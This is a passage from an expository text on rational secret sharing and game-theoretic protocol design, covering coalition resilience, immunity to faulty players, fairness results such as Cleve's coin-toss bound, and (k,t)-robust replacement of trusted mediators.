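Larger groups can do better, because the players outside a coalition may be able to finish the protocol without it. Abraham and colleagues' error-correcting protocol allows this for small coalitions. The first version of Asharov and Lindell's paper (2009) gives a payoff-independent protocol for several players with simultaneous channels, but it assumes that once one other player has learned the secret, a player does not care whether the rest learn it too. The journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011), gives a single protocol for all payoffs that grow at most polynomially. It takes a constant number of rounds on average and withstands the largest coalitions possible.

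The result for two players limits how large these coalitions can be. Suppose a payoff-independent protocol for four participants withstood every coalition of two. Two people could then run it by each acting as two participants, giving them a payoff-independent protocol for two players. No such protocol exists, so coalitions must contain fewer than half of the participants.

Below this limit, the players can lower the threshold before they reconstruct the secret. Suppose exactly five players take part in 5-out-of-9 sharing and two of them conspire. A joint computation can first give the five players new 3-out-of-5 shares of the same secret. The conspirators can't learn anything about the secret from their two new shares. When the players broadcast these shares, the other three can recover the secret even if the conspirators stay silent. Verification data lets those three discard false shares,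 except with negligible probability. The conspirators therefore gain nothing by withholding their shares, however much they would like to learn the secret alone.

### Players who gain by misleading others

So far, a deviating player has gained only by learning the secret or keeping it from others. Asharov and Lindell point out that a player may also gain if someone else accepts a false secret. For example, a company might benefit if a rival published false information and lost its reputation. The company might value this more than learning the secret.

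The protocols for simultaneous channels that Asharov and Lindell consider don't have this problem, but Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol does. In the example above, player 1 could stop in iteration 2 after receiving the 9. Player 2 would then output 0, the candidate from iteration 1. Both of Kol and Naor's protocols without simultaneous messages have the same problem. Kol and Naor accept it because they assume that players prefer learning the secret to anything else.

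If player 2 rejects every unconfirmed candidate, player 1 can learn the secret alone. Player 1 sees the signal first and can then stay silent, leaving player 2 with the correct candidate but no confirmation. Accepting unconfirmed candidates protects player 2 against this but lets player 1 mislead them.

Asharov and Lindell prove that, without simultaneous channels, no two-player protocol can work for every possible gain from misleading the other player. Such a protocol would have to resist even a malicious player, which they show is impossible.

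If the designer knows how much players gain from misleading others, the dealer can deter it by secretly telling each player that certain iterations are fake. If the other player stops in one of these, the player knows not to accept the candidate. Suppose misleading someone is worth 5, and each player independently knows of about 90% of the fake iterations. Stopping in a fake iteration then misleads the other player about 10% of the time, so it is worth about 0.5, less than the 1 for following the protocol.

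The extra information also makes the real iteration easier to identify, since players can rule out most of the tests. If an iteration that a player doesn't know to be fake has probability P of being real, stopping is worth about 3P + 0.5(1 − P), ignoring guesses, so P has to be below 0.2. This requires β to be below about 0.024, so the players need at least 41 iterations on average instead of about four.

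De and Pal describe a later protocol for non-simultaneous channels and say it works however much a player gains by misleading the others. Asharov and Lindell proved that no such protocol exists for two players in their model, so De and Pal's must rely on more players or different assumptions.

The table summarizes the main results on timing, coalitions and payoffs. Only the last row includes gains from misleading others. "Payoffs known" means that the designer knows at least an upper bound on the temptation to learn the secret alone.

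| Channel | Deviators | Payoffs known? | Possible? | Result due to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Up to m − 1 | Yes | Yes | Abraham and colleagues |
| Simultaneous | Fewer than half of at least three participants | No | Yes | *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* |
| Simultaneous or not | One of two players | No | No | Asharov and Lindell |
| Point-to-point, with rushing or arbitrary delays | Up to m − 1 | Yes | Yes, if players can't recognise the secret | Fuchsbauer and colleagues |
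| Broadcast with rushing | One player | No, but learning must matter enough | Yes, with enough honest players | Ong and colleagues |
| Non-simultaneous | One of two players, who may gain by misleading | All except the gain from misleading | No | Asharov and Lindell |

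## How k-resilience differs from Byzantine fault tolerance

Byzantine fault tolerance and k-resilience both assume a limit on how many players deviate from the protocol. Within that limit, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol protects the players who comply, whatever the others do, while a k-resilient protocol ensures only that deviating brings no gain, so compliant players may still be harmed if someone deviates anyway.

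The standard problem in fault tolerance is Byzantine agreement. Halpern describes it with n soldiers, up to t of whom may be traitors. One of the soldiers is a general, who prefers either to attack or to retreat. A protocol solves the problem if all the loyal soldiers make the same decision, and if that decision matches the general's preference when the general is loyal. The definition doesn't involve payoffs, so the traitors may profit from disrupting the protocol, lose by it, or have no aim at all.

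| | Byzantine fault tolerance | k-resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Who may deviate | Up to t players | Any one coalition of up to k players |
| Why they deviate | For any reason or none | To raise a member's payoff |
| What the protocol guarantees | The other players still get the right result | No coalition member gains |
| Why everyone else complies | The model assumes that they obey | They cannot gain by deviating either |
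| What the designer must know | How many players may be faulty | How large coalitions may be and, usually, the players' payoffs |

Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that at least n − t players follow the protocol even when they would gain by cheating. Under k-resilience, all n players may be selfish, and k can be as large as n − 1. The limits t and k are therefore not comparable. For example, a protocol that deters every coalition of six players out of seven may fail if a single machine breaks.

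### Immunity to other players' behaviour

Abraham and colleagues express fault tolerance in terms of payoffs. A joint strategy σ is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t players, every joint alternative τ_T and every player i outside T,

Uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ Uᵢ(σ).

Under t-immunity, up to t players cannot lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do. k-resilience requires the opposite inequality, Uᵢ(σ_−C, τ_C) ≤ Uᵢ(σ), for the players inside the deviating coalition C, so they cannot gain by deviating. A designer therefore needs to know what the compliant players value to check immunity, and what the deviators value to check resilience.

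Abraham and colleagues also describe immunity by supposing that, before the game starts, nature picks up to t players and gives them any payoffs. The strategy is t-immune if the remaining players never suffer from what these players then choose to do. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern suggest that a Byzantine player is, in this sense, a rational player whose goals the designer doesn't know. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires immunity to hold even if the Byzantine players work together and share their private information.

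*Gamu Blue* (2024) equates t-immunity with security against up to t Byzantine players. This is right only if the payoffs reflect everything the protocol should protect. According to Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, classical work on multiparty computation aims at essentially t-immunity, in that no t players can discover the others' private inputs or stop them from learning the result. But a t-immune protocol may leak a player's input if the leak doesn't lower that player's payoff.

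Immunity also doesn't require the outcome to be good, whereas a fault-tolerant protocol must produce the right result despite faults. If all five players in a 3-out-of-5 scheme stay silent, no two of them can make the others worse off, and no two can gain by deviating. Silence is therefore both 2-immune and 2-resilient, although nobody learns the secret.

A graded version of immunity allows limited harm. In *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013), a strategy is (t, r)-immune if t deviating players can harm the others only up to a limit set by r. This is useful when some loss is unavoidable, as when a missing participant slows everyone else down.

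### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Halpern gives an example of resilience without immunity. Suppose n players are bargaining. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But it is not even 1-immune, since one player who leaves reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

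This makes staying risky in a large group. Suppose each of the other players leaves with probability 1%, independently and for no good reason. In a group of ten, a player who stays has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.99⁹, or about 1.83. In a group of 100, the expected payoff falls to about 0.74, and the player would do better to leave. Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium. Each player then gets 1 instead of 2, but the equilibrium is immune to any number of deviators, because a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do.

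Secret sharing has the same weakness when reconstruction needs every share. With 7-out-of-7 sharing, Abraham and colleagues' protocol is 6-resilient, but one spiteful player who never sends a share prevents everyone from learning the secret. The protocol is not 1-immune because the other players' payoffs fall from 1 to 0.

A protocol can also be immune without being resilient. Suppose seven players hold 5-out-of-7 shares and all broadcast them in a single round, and sending a share lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. If one player stays silent, the other six shares are more than enough to reconstruct the secret. If one player sends a false share, the others can correct it with the decoding method described earlier. A single deviator therefore harms nobody, so the protocol is 1-immune. But a player gets 0.9 by broadcasting and 1 by staying silent, so the protocol is not even 1-resilient.

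The redundancy that makes the protocol fault-tolerant also gives each player an incentive to stay silent, because the group can recover the secret even if any one share is missing. If three players stay silent for this reason, the remaining four broadcast too few shares to recover the secret. Assuming that at most one player will be silent may be realistic for machines that fail independently, but not for players who can free-ride, because all seven have the same incentive.

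Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern make a similar point in a 2011 review of work that combines game theory and fault tolerance. If sending messages uses bandwidth that players would rather save, it is an equilibrium for nobody to send any, even when the protocol they are supposed to run can tolerate many failures.

Even without a cost of sending, any three players in the 5-out-of-7 protocol can withhold their shares and be the only ones to learn the secret, as in the earlier 3-out-of-5 example. The protocol is therefore not 3-resilient, though it is still 1-immune.

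If following the protocol takes no effort, however, immunity does rule out profitable deviations by coalitions of the size it covers. In the running example, coalition members gain only if outsiders fail to learn the secret, so t deviators who cannot prevent anyone else from learning it have nothing to gain. In two-player games where one player's gain always equals the other's loss, 1-resilience and 1-immunity coincide, because a deviation helps the deviator if and only if it hurts the opponent. The two guarantees differ when players can save themselves effort without hurting anyone, or can hurt others without benefiting themselves.

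### What happens when players stop cooperating

Many of the protocols described above deter cheating with a threat to stop. Game theorists call such a response a punishment strategy. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern define a joint strategy ρ as a k-punishment strategy for σ if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every member i of C and every joint alternative τ_C,

Uᵢ(ρ_−C, τ_C) < Uᵢ(σ).

If everyone outside the coalition plays the punishment strategy ρ, each coalition member is worse off than if everyone had followed the protocol. In secret sharing, staying silent punishes any coalition of fewer than m players that doesn't know the secret yet. Everyone then gets 0 instead of 1, including the players who carry out the punishment.

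The threat of withholding the secret deters only players who want to learn it. Kol and Naor explain that a protocol can punish rational players this way, but malicious players "simply do not care about learning". A saboteur who wants nobody to learn the secret can even exploit the threat, because breaking a rule once makes all the other players abandon the protocol.

With 7-out-of-7 sharing, no rule could stop a saboteur from keeping everyone from learning the secret, because the players need the saboteur's share. With 5-out-of-7 sharing, the other six players have enough shares to succeed. But if the mediator punishes any failure to send a valid message by stopping, as in Abraham and colleagues' basic protocol, one silent player still prevents everyone from learning the secret.

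Accidents such as lost messages can also trigger the punishment. Suppose ten players with 10-out-of-10 shares run Gordon and Katz's protocol, and each message has a 0.1% chance of getting lost. All ten messages arrive in about 99% of iterations. With β = 0.3, the players need only a few iterations, and everyone learns the secret about 97% of the time. If learning it alone were worth 100 instead of 3, the protocol would need more tests to deter selfish players. It would then take about 100 iterations on average, and a message would get lost before the end in about half of all runs.

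Forgiving such lapses creates the opposite problem, because a kind player can undermine the equilibrium just as a spiteful one can. If two players run the protocol and player 2 keeps sending shares even after player 1 has withheld one, player 1 can withhold every share and be certain of learning the secret alone.

Abraham and colleagues solve this by fixing in advance how many failures to tolerate. Their modified mediator continues as long as at least n − t players send valid shares. With 5-out-of-7 sharing and t = 1, a single saboteur can no longer stop the protocol, but a single lazy player also goes unpunished. This approach requires enough spare shares, so it cannot help in n-out-of-n sharing.

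### Fairness against malicious and rational players

A protocol is fair if one player can get the result only when everyone else gets it too. Multiparty computation can guarantee fairness when most players are honest, even if the rest are malicious, but this is impossible in general without an honest majority.

The difficulty already appears when two players toss a coin by exchanging messages. Suppose player 1 picks a random bit x and sends it encrypted. Player 2 replies with a random bit y, and player 1 then reveals the key to x. The coin is x ⊕ y. Player 1 sees the result before revealing the key, and can withhold it if the result is unwelcome. If player 2 then replaces the missing bit with a random one, player 1 effectively gets a second toss. Player 1's favoured result therefore comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

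The players can reduce this advantage by tossing many coins and taking the majority result. Quitting then changes the balance by at most one toss, so the advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r over r rounds. But no protocol of this kind can eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered any protocol with r rounds in which two honest players output the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. At least one of the players can shift the probability of some result in the other's output by

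ε / (4r + 1)

or more. If honest players always agree, then ε = 1/2. In a protocol with 100 rounds, a cheater can therefore make some result come up at least 50.12% of the time.

The proof compares what each player would output if the other quit. Before any messages, these default bits are independent, so if both are fair they match only half the time. At the end they match with probability 1/2 + ε, so at least one message must make a match more likely. The player about to send that message can already compute their own default bit. If it is the result they want, they send the message and then quit, which makes the other player more likely to output the same bit. If not, they quit at once. Cleve lists 4r + 1 attacks, each of which consists only of quitting at some point, and shows that their average effect is at least the bound above, so at least one attack must reach that bound.

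The result extends to larger groups. If half the players may be faulty, we can treat each half as a single player, and one of the halves can bias the coin.

Computing an exclusive or fairly would contradict Cleve's theorem, because two players could each enter a random bit and use the result as a coin flip. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two players who may be malicious can still compute some interesting functions fairly. Many researchers had concluded for two decades that this was impossible.

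Their protocol works for the millionaires' problem, in which two players want to know who is richer. Suppose each has between 1 and 10 million, and they want to know whether player 1 has more than player 2. The protocol has ten iterations, and each player learns the answer in the iteration that matches their own wealth. Player 1 receives a message first in each iteration. If player 1 stops in iteration k and player 2 doesn't yet know the answer, player 2 assumes that player 1 has k million and works out the answer from that.

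Suppose player 1 has 4 million and player 2 has 7 million. Player 1 learns in iteration 4 that the answer is no and immediately stops. Player 2 assumes that player 1 has 4 million and also concludes that the answer is no. If player 1 waits until iteration 6 to stop, player 2 assumes 6 million and reaches the same conclusion. From iteration 8 on, player 2 already has the answer. If player 1 stops in iteration 2, player 2 acts as if player 1 had entered 2 million, but player 1 hasn't learned anything.

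This method needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible inputs. It also works for AND, OR and every other yes-or-no function that does not contain an exclusive or, meaning that no choice of two inputs for each player produces the pattern of an exclusive-or table. Gordon and colleagues found that some functions that contain an exclusive or can also be computed fairly, but they require more rounds. The following table shows one such function, with three possible inputs for player 1 and two for player 2.

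| Player 1's input | Result if player 2 enters 0 | Result if player 2 enters 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are an exclusive or. But player 1 can force a result of 1 by entering 2, even if a trusted party does the computation, so player 2 can't rely on the result as a fair coin toss.

*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) provides an exact test for whether two players can fairly compute a function that gives both of them the same one-bit result. They can do so exactly when some weighted sum of the rows of the function's table, or of its columns, consists only of zeros or only of ones. The weights must add up to 1 and may be negative. Exclusive or fails the test because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), as are its columns, so every weighted sum has the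 form (1 − w, w). These two entries add up to 1, so they can't both be 0 or both be 1. The table above passes because its last row consists of ones.

Fairness is possible with rational players in some cases where it is impossible with malicious ones. Gordon and Katz's protocol doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because a cheater still has a large chance of success. At β = 0.3, a malicious player who withholds a share in the first iteration learns the secret alone 30% of the time, but a rational player won't take that gamble.

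Groce and Katz (2012), in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, extend this approach to any function two players may want to compute. Let a be a player's payoff when both output the right answer, b when only that player does, c when only the other player does, and d when neither does. They assume that b > a ≥ d ≥ c. They then imagine a trusted party who gives the result to both players or to neither. If using the trusted party honestly is a strict equilibrium, the players can replace that party with a protocol.

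The condition explains an apparently discouraging result from 2011. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay had studied players who compute the exclusive or of two random bits, with b = 1, c = −1 and a = d = 0. They showed that no fair protocol for these players could be right more than half the time. Groce and Katz point out that such players have no reason to compute anything. Cooperating is worth 0, and if both players simply guess, each also expects 0. If both players being right is worth 1/2 instead, cooperating is worth 1/2 and guessing only

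¼·½ + ¼·1 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·0 = 1/8.

The players now prefer to use the trusted party, and a fair protocol exists, provided that they cannot enter false inputs.

In the protocol, the players first run an ordinary secure computation that secretly chooses one iteration as the real one. Each iteration is chosen with probability p if no earlier one was. The computation also prepares a sequence of answers for each player. Before the real iteration, these are random guesses based only on that player's input, and from then on they are correct. The players take turns sending what the other needs to read the next answer. If one player stops, the other outputs the last answer they received.

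The protocol doesn't need simultaneous broadcast. Player 2 sends first in each iteration, so player 1 is always the first to see a correct answer and is the only one who might gain by stopping. In the exclusive-or example with p = 0.2, the answer player 1 has just seen comes from the real iteration with probability at most 1/3, so stopping is worth at most ⅓·1 + ⅔·⅛ = 5/12, less than the 1/2 for continuing.

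The condition can fail when players can change their inputs. In the exclusive-or example, a player who lies about their bit is the only one to learn the right answer. Lying therefore raises their payoff from 1/2 to 1, even with a trusted party. For this reason, Groce and Katz's general theorem requires that players have no incentive to misreport their inputs. Players who reconstruct a secret from signed shares don't have this incentive.

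Neither kind of fairness implies the other. Players may not want to use a protocol that is fair even against malicious opponents if they would rather abort than let the other player learn the answer. Groce and Katz conjecture that, when players can deviate in any way, rational fairness is possible only if the function allows full fairness or their condition holds. Their protocol is also only an approximate equilibrium. It has a fixed number of iterations, and a player would gain by stopping in the last one in the unlikely event that the real iteration had not yet come. Kol and Naor's objection based on backward induction therefore applies.

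If the players' preferences are known, coin tossing can be much easier. Suppose player 1 wants heads, player 2 wants tails, and anyone who quits loses the toss. Quitting then never helps in the protocol with the encrypted bit. If both players want heads, quitting can count as tails. Neither player then has a reason to quit, but a saboteur can force tails every time by quitting, so the protocol is 1-resilient but not 1-immune.

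*Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) discusses protocols for larger groups that give no coalition an incentive to deviate. Earlier work showed that such protocols can withstand majority coalitions, but only for certain patterns of preferences in which each player wants exactly one of the possible results. A designer who relies on incentives must therefore know what the players want, whereas protection against malicious players doesn't depend on their preferences.

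### Choosing between the models

Resilience is the better model when most participants can gain by cheating and can change the software they run, as when rival companies combine confidential data. If each company would like to be the only one to learn the result, it makes little sense to assume that more than half will follow the protocol. Fault tolerance fits better when most people run the software unmodified and the main dangers are breakdowns and a few attackers. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern note that many users of the file-sharing program BitTorrent keep uploading after their own downloads have finished, although they arguably have no selfish reason to.

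File sharing also shows how easily a designer can be wrong about payoffs. Users can download files whether or not they share any, and sharing uses bandwidth and may lead to lawsuits, so a simple model predicts that nobody will share. Studies of the Gnutella network found that almost 70% of users shared nothing, as the model predicts, but that the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy providing files for others. Other people might sabotage such a network because they object to copyright violations.

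In secret sharing, one mistaken payoff can break a resilient protocol. Suppose the designer chooses α = 0.3 because learning the secret alone seems to be worth 3, but it is worth 5 to one player. That player expects 1.5 from withholding and 1 from cooperating. If the player withholds, nobody learns the secret 70% of the time, and otherwise only that player does. The single-round 5-out-of-7 protocol would still work if this player stayed silent, even for reasons nobody foresaw.

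Bribes from outside have the same effect as mistaken payoffs. With α = 0.3, cooperating is worth 0.1 more than withholding, so any larger bribe makes a player withhold. Lowering α to 0.1 raises this threshold to 0.7, but the protocol then takes ten stages on average instead of about three. No choice of α protects against a bribe of 1 or more. Immunity limits the number of bribed players rather than the size of the bribe. With signed 5-out-of-7 shares, the remaining players can still recover the secret if two players are paid any amount to stay silent, but not if three are.

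Bribery also means that the number of selfish players who join the malicious ones may depend on how many malicious players there are. According to *STAKE* (2026), which deals with double spending on blockchains, Byzantine players can more easily draw rational players into a coalition as their share of the system grows. A designer can respond by outbidding the Byzantine players. *SNARE* (2026) contrasts punishment with baiting, which pays members of a coalition to expose it.

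When an attacker takes over several machines, the right model depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to learn the secret before anyone else, we can treat the machines as a coalition with a known payoff, and k-resilience applies if there are at most k of them. If the attacker wants to disrupt the system, or has an aim that the designer can't guess, only immunity protects against the attack.

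A designer who knows which kinds of unexpected behaviour are likely can plan for those alone. Abraham and colleagues suggest limiting the payoffs that nature may assign, so that players in a file-sharing network, for example, are either ordinary or altruistic. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern give another example, a system of virtual money that people earn by doing each other favours. It will almost certainly attract some people who hoard money and perhaps a few who work for nothing. Planning only for these people is like building a computer system that tolerates crashes but not arbitrary faults. It takes fewer resources but gives no protection against other kinds of behaviour.

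Many real systems face selfish coalitions and unpredictable players at the same time. A protocol that is both k-resilient and t-immune may not be enough, because a malicious player can help a coalition that could not have gained alone. In 3-out-of-5 sharing, two selfish players cannot recover the secret by themselves, but they can if a third player gives them a share out of spite. Abraham and colleagues therefore define (k,t)-robustness, which requires resilience to hold whatever t other players do.

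## Coalitions and faulty players together

A faulty player can help a selfish coalition by staying silent. Suppose all five players in a 3-out-of-5 scheme broadcast signed shares in a single round. This protocol is 2-resilient, as we saw earlier. It is also 2-immune, because two faulty players cannot stop the other three from pooling their shares. Suppose player 5 is faulty and stays silent. If players 3 and 4 follow the protocol, players 1 to 4 broadcast their shares, and everyone learns the secret and gets a payoff of 1. If players 3 and 4 withhold their shares, players 1 and 2 have only two shares and learn nothing. Players 3 and 4 can each combine those two shares with their own, so they learn the secret and get more than 1.

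A (k,t)-robust protocol has to withstand such combinations. A joint strategy σ is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and, for every coalition C of at most k players, every set T of at most t other players, all joint alternatives τ_C and τ_T, and every member i of C,

Uᵢ(σ_−(C∪T), τ_C, τ_T) ≤ Uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T).

The right-hand side is what player i gets by complying while the players in T misbehave. The coalition must not be able to get player i more than that by deviating, even if it knows who is faulty and what they will do. In the example, this condition fails for C = {3, 4} and T = {5}, so the example is not (2,1)-robust. It is (1,1)-robust, because three players still broadcast whatever one selfish and one faulty player do.

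Abraham and colleagues' formal definition from 2006 contains only the inequality. In 2008, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern added t-immunity and allowed the players in C and T to talk privately and pool their information. Coalition-proof equilibrium cannot account for faulty players because, as *STAKE* notes, it requires every player to be rational, and nobody knows the payoffs of Byzantine players.

The names vary here too. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, use "(k,t)-robust" for the all-gain version, in which the inequality needs to hold for only one member of C, and "strongly (k,t)-robust" for the version above. The main thresholds in this section are the same for both.

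### Two related models

Economists had already studied faulty players. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, considers a planner who knows that at most t players may fail to act in their own interest, but not who they are, how many there are or what they will do. Each non-faulty player's strategy must be a best response to those of the other non-faulty players, whatever the faulty ones do. The main theorem shows that a suitable game can implement any rule for choosing an outcome from the players' preferences, if the rule satisfies k-monotonicity and no veto power, there are n ≥ 3 players who all have the same information, and t is less than n/2 − 1. With seven players, this allows up to two faulty ones.

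Eliaz's condition doesn't require immunity. Suppose five neighbours can each play loud music, which everyone dislikes, including the person playing it. Staying quiet is best for each neighbour whatever the rest do, so Eliaz's condition holds for any number of faulty neighbours. But a neighbour who plays music anyway makes the others worse off, so everyone staying quiet is not even 1-immune. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern compare Eliaz's condition to (0,t)-robustness. The inequality in (1,t)-robustness is a closer match, because (0,t)-robustness doesn't check whether any player gains by deviating.

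Kalai (2023) expresses Eliaz's condition with a single number, a deterrence index D. An equilibrium tolerates t faulty players exactly when t < D. In the single-round 3-out-of-5 protocol, broadcasting is still a best response if one other player stays silent, but not if two stay silent, so D = 2.

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos also combined rational and malicious players in their 2006 paper *Rationality and adversarial behavior in multi-party computation*. According to Abraham and colleagues, who worked independently, the paper's result resembles the k = 1 case of the condition n > 2k + 2t discussed below. When k = 1, that condition is again t < n/2 − 1.

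Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos's protocol doesn't seem to require the designer to know the payoffs, because they define a small error differently. In their model, following the protocol has to be nearly optimal only with probability 1 − ε, and in the remaining runs a player can gain any amount by deviating. A protocol that gives a player a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10,000,000 can therefore satisfy their definition, although the average gain is 10. In an ε-(k,t)-robust equilibrium, the average gain must be at most ε, so the designer has to know how large the gains can be.

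### What it means to replace a mediator

The main question about (k,t)-robustness is when players can replace a trusted mediator with cheap talk. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern start from an underlying game in which each player has a private input and makes one move. Before moving, the players either consult a mediator or talk among themselves. A cheap-talk protocol implements an equilibrium of the mediator game if it is (k,t)-robust and, for every combination of inputs, leads to the same moves with the same probabilities.

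Three companies could hire an auditing firm as their mediator, but Abraham, Dolev and Halpern argue that groups on the internet may change too quickly to find a mediator whom everyone trusts. They acknowledge that their protocols replace trust in a mediator with trust in private channels and sometimes in a public-key infrastructure, which is a reliable record of who owns which public key.

The following game shows what a mediator can add. The row player's payoff comes first.

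| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The mediator chooses Up–Left, Up–Right or Down–Left with probability 1/3 each, and tells each player only their own move. If the row player hears "Down", the column player must be playing Left, so obeying yields 4 and disobeying yields 3. If the row player hears "Up", Left and Right are equally likely, and both moves have an expected payoff of 2. The same holds for the column player. Obeying is therefore an equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 8/3.

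Two players cannot achieve this by talking, at least without cryptography. They choose their moves independently after the conversation, so if Down and Right were both still possible, they would sometimes get 0 each, which never happens with the mediator. Every conversation must therefore settle at least one player's move. When the outcome is meant to be Up–Left, a player who knows the other's move can switch and get 4 instead of 3. This outcome occurs a third of the time, so at least one of the two players can gain 1/6 or more on average.

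### Functions that fail even with a mediator

A protocol that replaces a mediator cannot remove incentives to lie to the mediator. Halpern and Teague use a classification by Shoham and Tennenholtz, who call a function non-cooperatively computable if telling the truth to a trusted party is an equilibrium. In their model, players may lie or refuse to take part, and their first priority is to learn the true value, followed by keeping it from others.

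Parity fails this test because, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, a player who lies about their bit is the only one to learn the answer. The majority of three random bits passes it. Suppose player 1 has a 1 and reports a 0. If the announced majority is 0, player 1 can't tell whether both other bits are 0, in which case the announcement is correct, or only one is, in which case it is wrong. Player 1's best guess is then 1, so a player who lies this way ends up with the wrong answer a quarter of the time overall. A player who cares most about learning the answer therefore tells the truth.

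Numerical payoffs can change this conclusion. In the running example, lying gives player 1 a payoff of 1, 3 or −1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 1.5, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Player 1 would be honest only if learning the answer alone were worth at most 2.

Faulty players can enter false inputs for no reason, so Abraham and colleagues accept any answer that is correct for some set of inputs differing from the true ones in at most t places. This rule is reasonable for a median. If five people have the values 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the person with 3 enters 1,000, the median only moves from 5 to 8. The rule is useless for parity, because allowing for even one false bit makes both answers acceptable. Abraham and colleagues also mention averages, but a single false input can change an average by any amount unless the inputs are bounded.

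### How many players a replacement needs

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern show that the players can replace any mediator under the conditions listed in the table. These conditions refine the 2006 results, which required n > k + 2t and a punishment strategy in the cases that the last two rows now cover.

| Condition | What the players need | Accuracy | Must payoffs be known? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
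| n > 3k + 3t | Private channels | Exact | No | Has a fixed limit |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy | Exact | Yes | No limit, but the average doesn't depend on payoffs |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Within ε | Yes, to keep gains below ε | The average doesn't depend on payoffs or ε |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Within ε | Yes | The average depends on payoffs, and on ε if there is no punishment |
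| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Within ε | Yes | The same as for n > k + 3t |

The first three conditions follow from the number of spare shares. The players hold every intermediate value of the mediator's calculation as shares, as in the earlier secret-sharing protocols. Let m be the number of shares needed to recover a value. Since faulty players may give their shares to a coalition, m must be at least k + t + 1, which leaves n − m spare shares.

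- Correcting a false share takes two spare shares. To correct k + t of them, the players need n − m ≥ 2k + 2t, and therefore n > 3k + 3t.
- Detecting a false share takes only one spare share, and detection is enough if the threat of punishment deters the coalition. No threat deters a faulty player, so the players still have to correct t false shares. They need n − m ≥ k + 2t, and therefore n > 2k + 3t.
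- With verification data and broadcast, the players can tell which shares are false and discard them, except with a small probability. Each discarded share takes one spare share, so they need n − m ≥ k + t, and therefore n > 2k + 2t.

With fewer players, a coalition may be able to prevent everyone else from getting the result. If there is no punishment to deter this, the players can reveal the result so gradually that whenever one player can name it with probability p, everyone else can do so with probability at least p − ε. A smaller ε requires more steps, so the running time in this case depends on ε.

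Abraham, Dolev and Halpern's theorem for n > k + 3t requires a punishment strategy, but their introduction doesn't mention one. The proof idea supports the introduction, because with n > k + 3t the players can set up a public-key infrastructure themselves, and the protocol for n > k + t then works without a punishment.

A punishment strategy isn't always available. It has to work against k + t players, which leaves n − k − t to carry it out. If this number is at most t, then t faulty players could inflict the same punishment, which t-immunity rules out. So a (k,t)-robust equilibrium can have such a punishment only if n > k + 2t. (The 2008 paper prints the excluded range as n ≤ 2k + t, but its argument gives n ≤ k + 2t.)

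For seven players, the conditions allow the following coalition sizes. A dash means that not even k = 0 is possible.

| Condition | Largest k if t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 1 | 0 | – |
| n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| n > k + 3t | 6 | 3 | 0 | – |
| n > k + t | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Every smaller k is also possible. With a public-key infrastructure, t can be as high as 6, and the largest possible k falls by one for each additional faulty player.

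With seven players and cryptography but no public-key infrastructure, planning for one faulty player reduces the largest coalition that can be tolerated from six to three, and planning for two means that not even one selfish player can be tolerated. Without cryptography, a punishment strategy allows a larger coalition among seven players only if none of them is faulty. It also allows six players to tolerate a coalition of size k = 1 and t = 1 faulty player, since 2k + 3t = 5 < 6, whereas this would take seven players without a punishment strategy.

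The numbers in the table apply only if the mediator game has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. No seven-player secret-sharing game has one for k = 4 and t = 2. If two faulty players withhold their shares, five remain, so m, the number of shares needed to recover the secret, can be at most 5. But four selfish players and two faulty ones hold six shares, which is enough to recover the secret. They can then stop the seventh player from learning it by giving the mediator nothing.

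### Why a fixed limit makes punishment useless

In 2006, Abraham and colleagues conjectured that thresholds of this kind were the best possible, and in 2008 Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved matching lower bounds. One of these bounds shows that if 2k + 3t < n ≤ 3k + 3t, the players may need a protocol with no limit on its length, even if they have a punishment strategy.

The smallest case has three players, k = 1 and t = 0. The players hold unsigned 2-out-of-3 shares of a secret that is either 0 or 1, and each must output a bit. A player gets −3 for a wrong output, 1 if everyone is right, and 2 for being right when someone else is wrong. Honesty is an equilibrium when a mediator rebuilds the secret. If the shares are inconsistent, the mediator tells everyone 0, and a player who caused this by lying has an expected payoff of at most −1/2.

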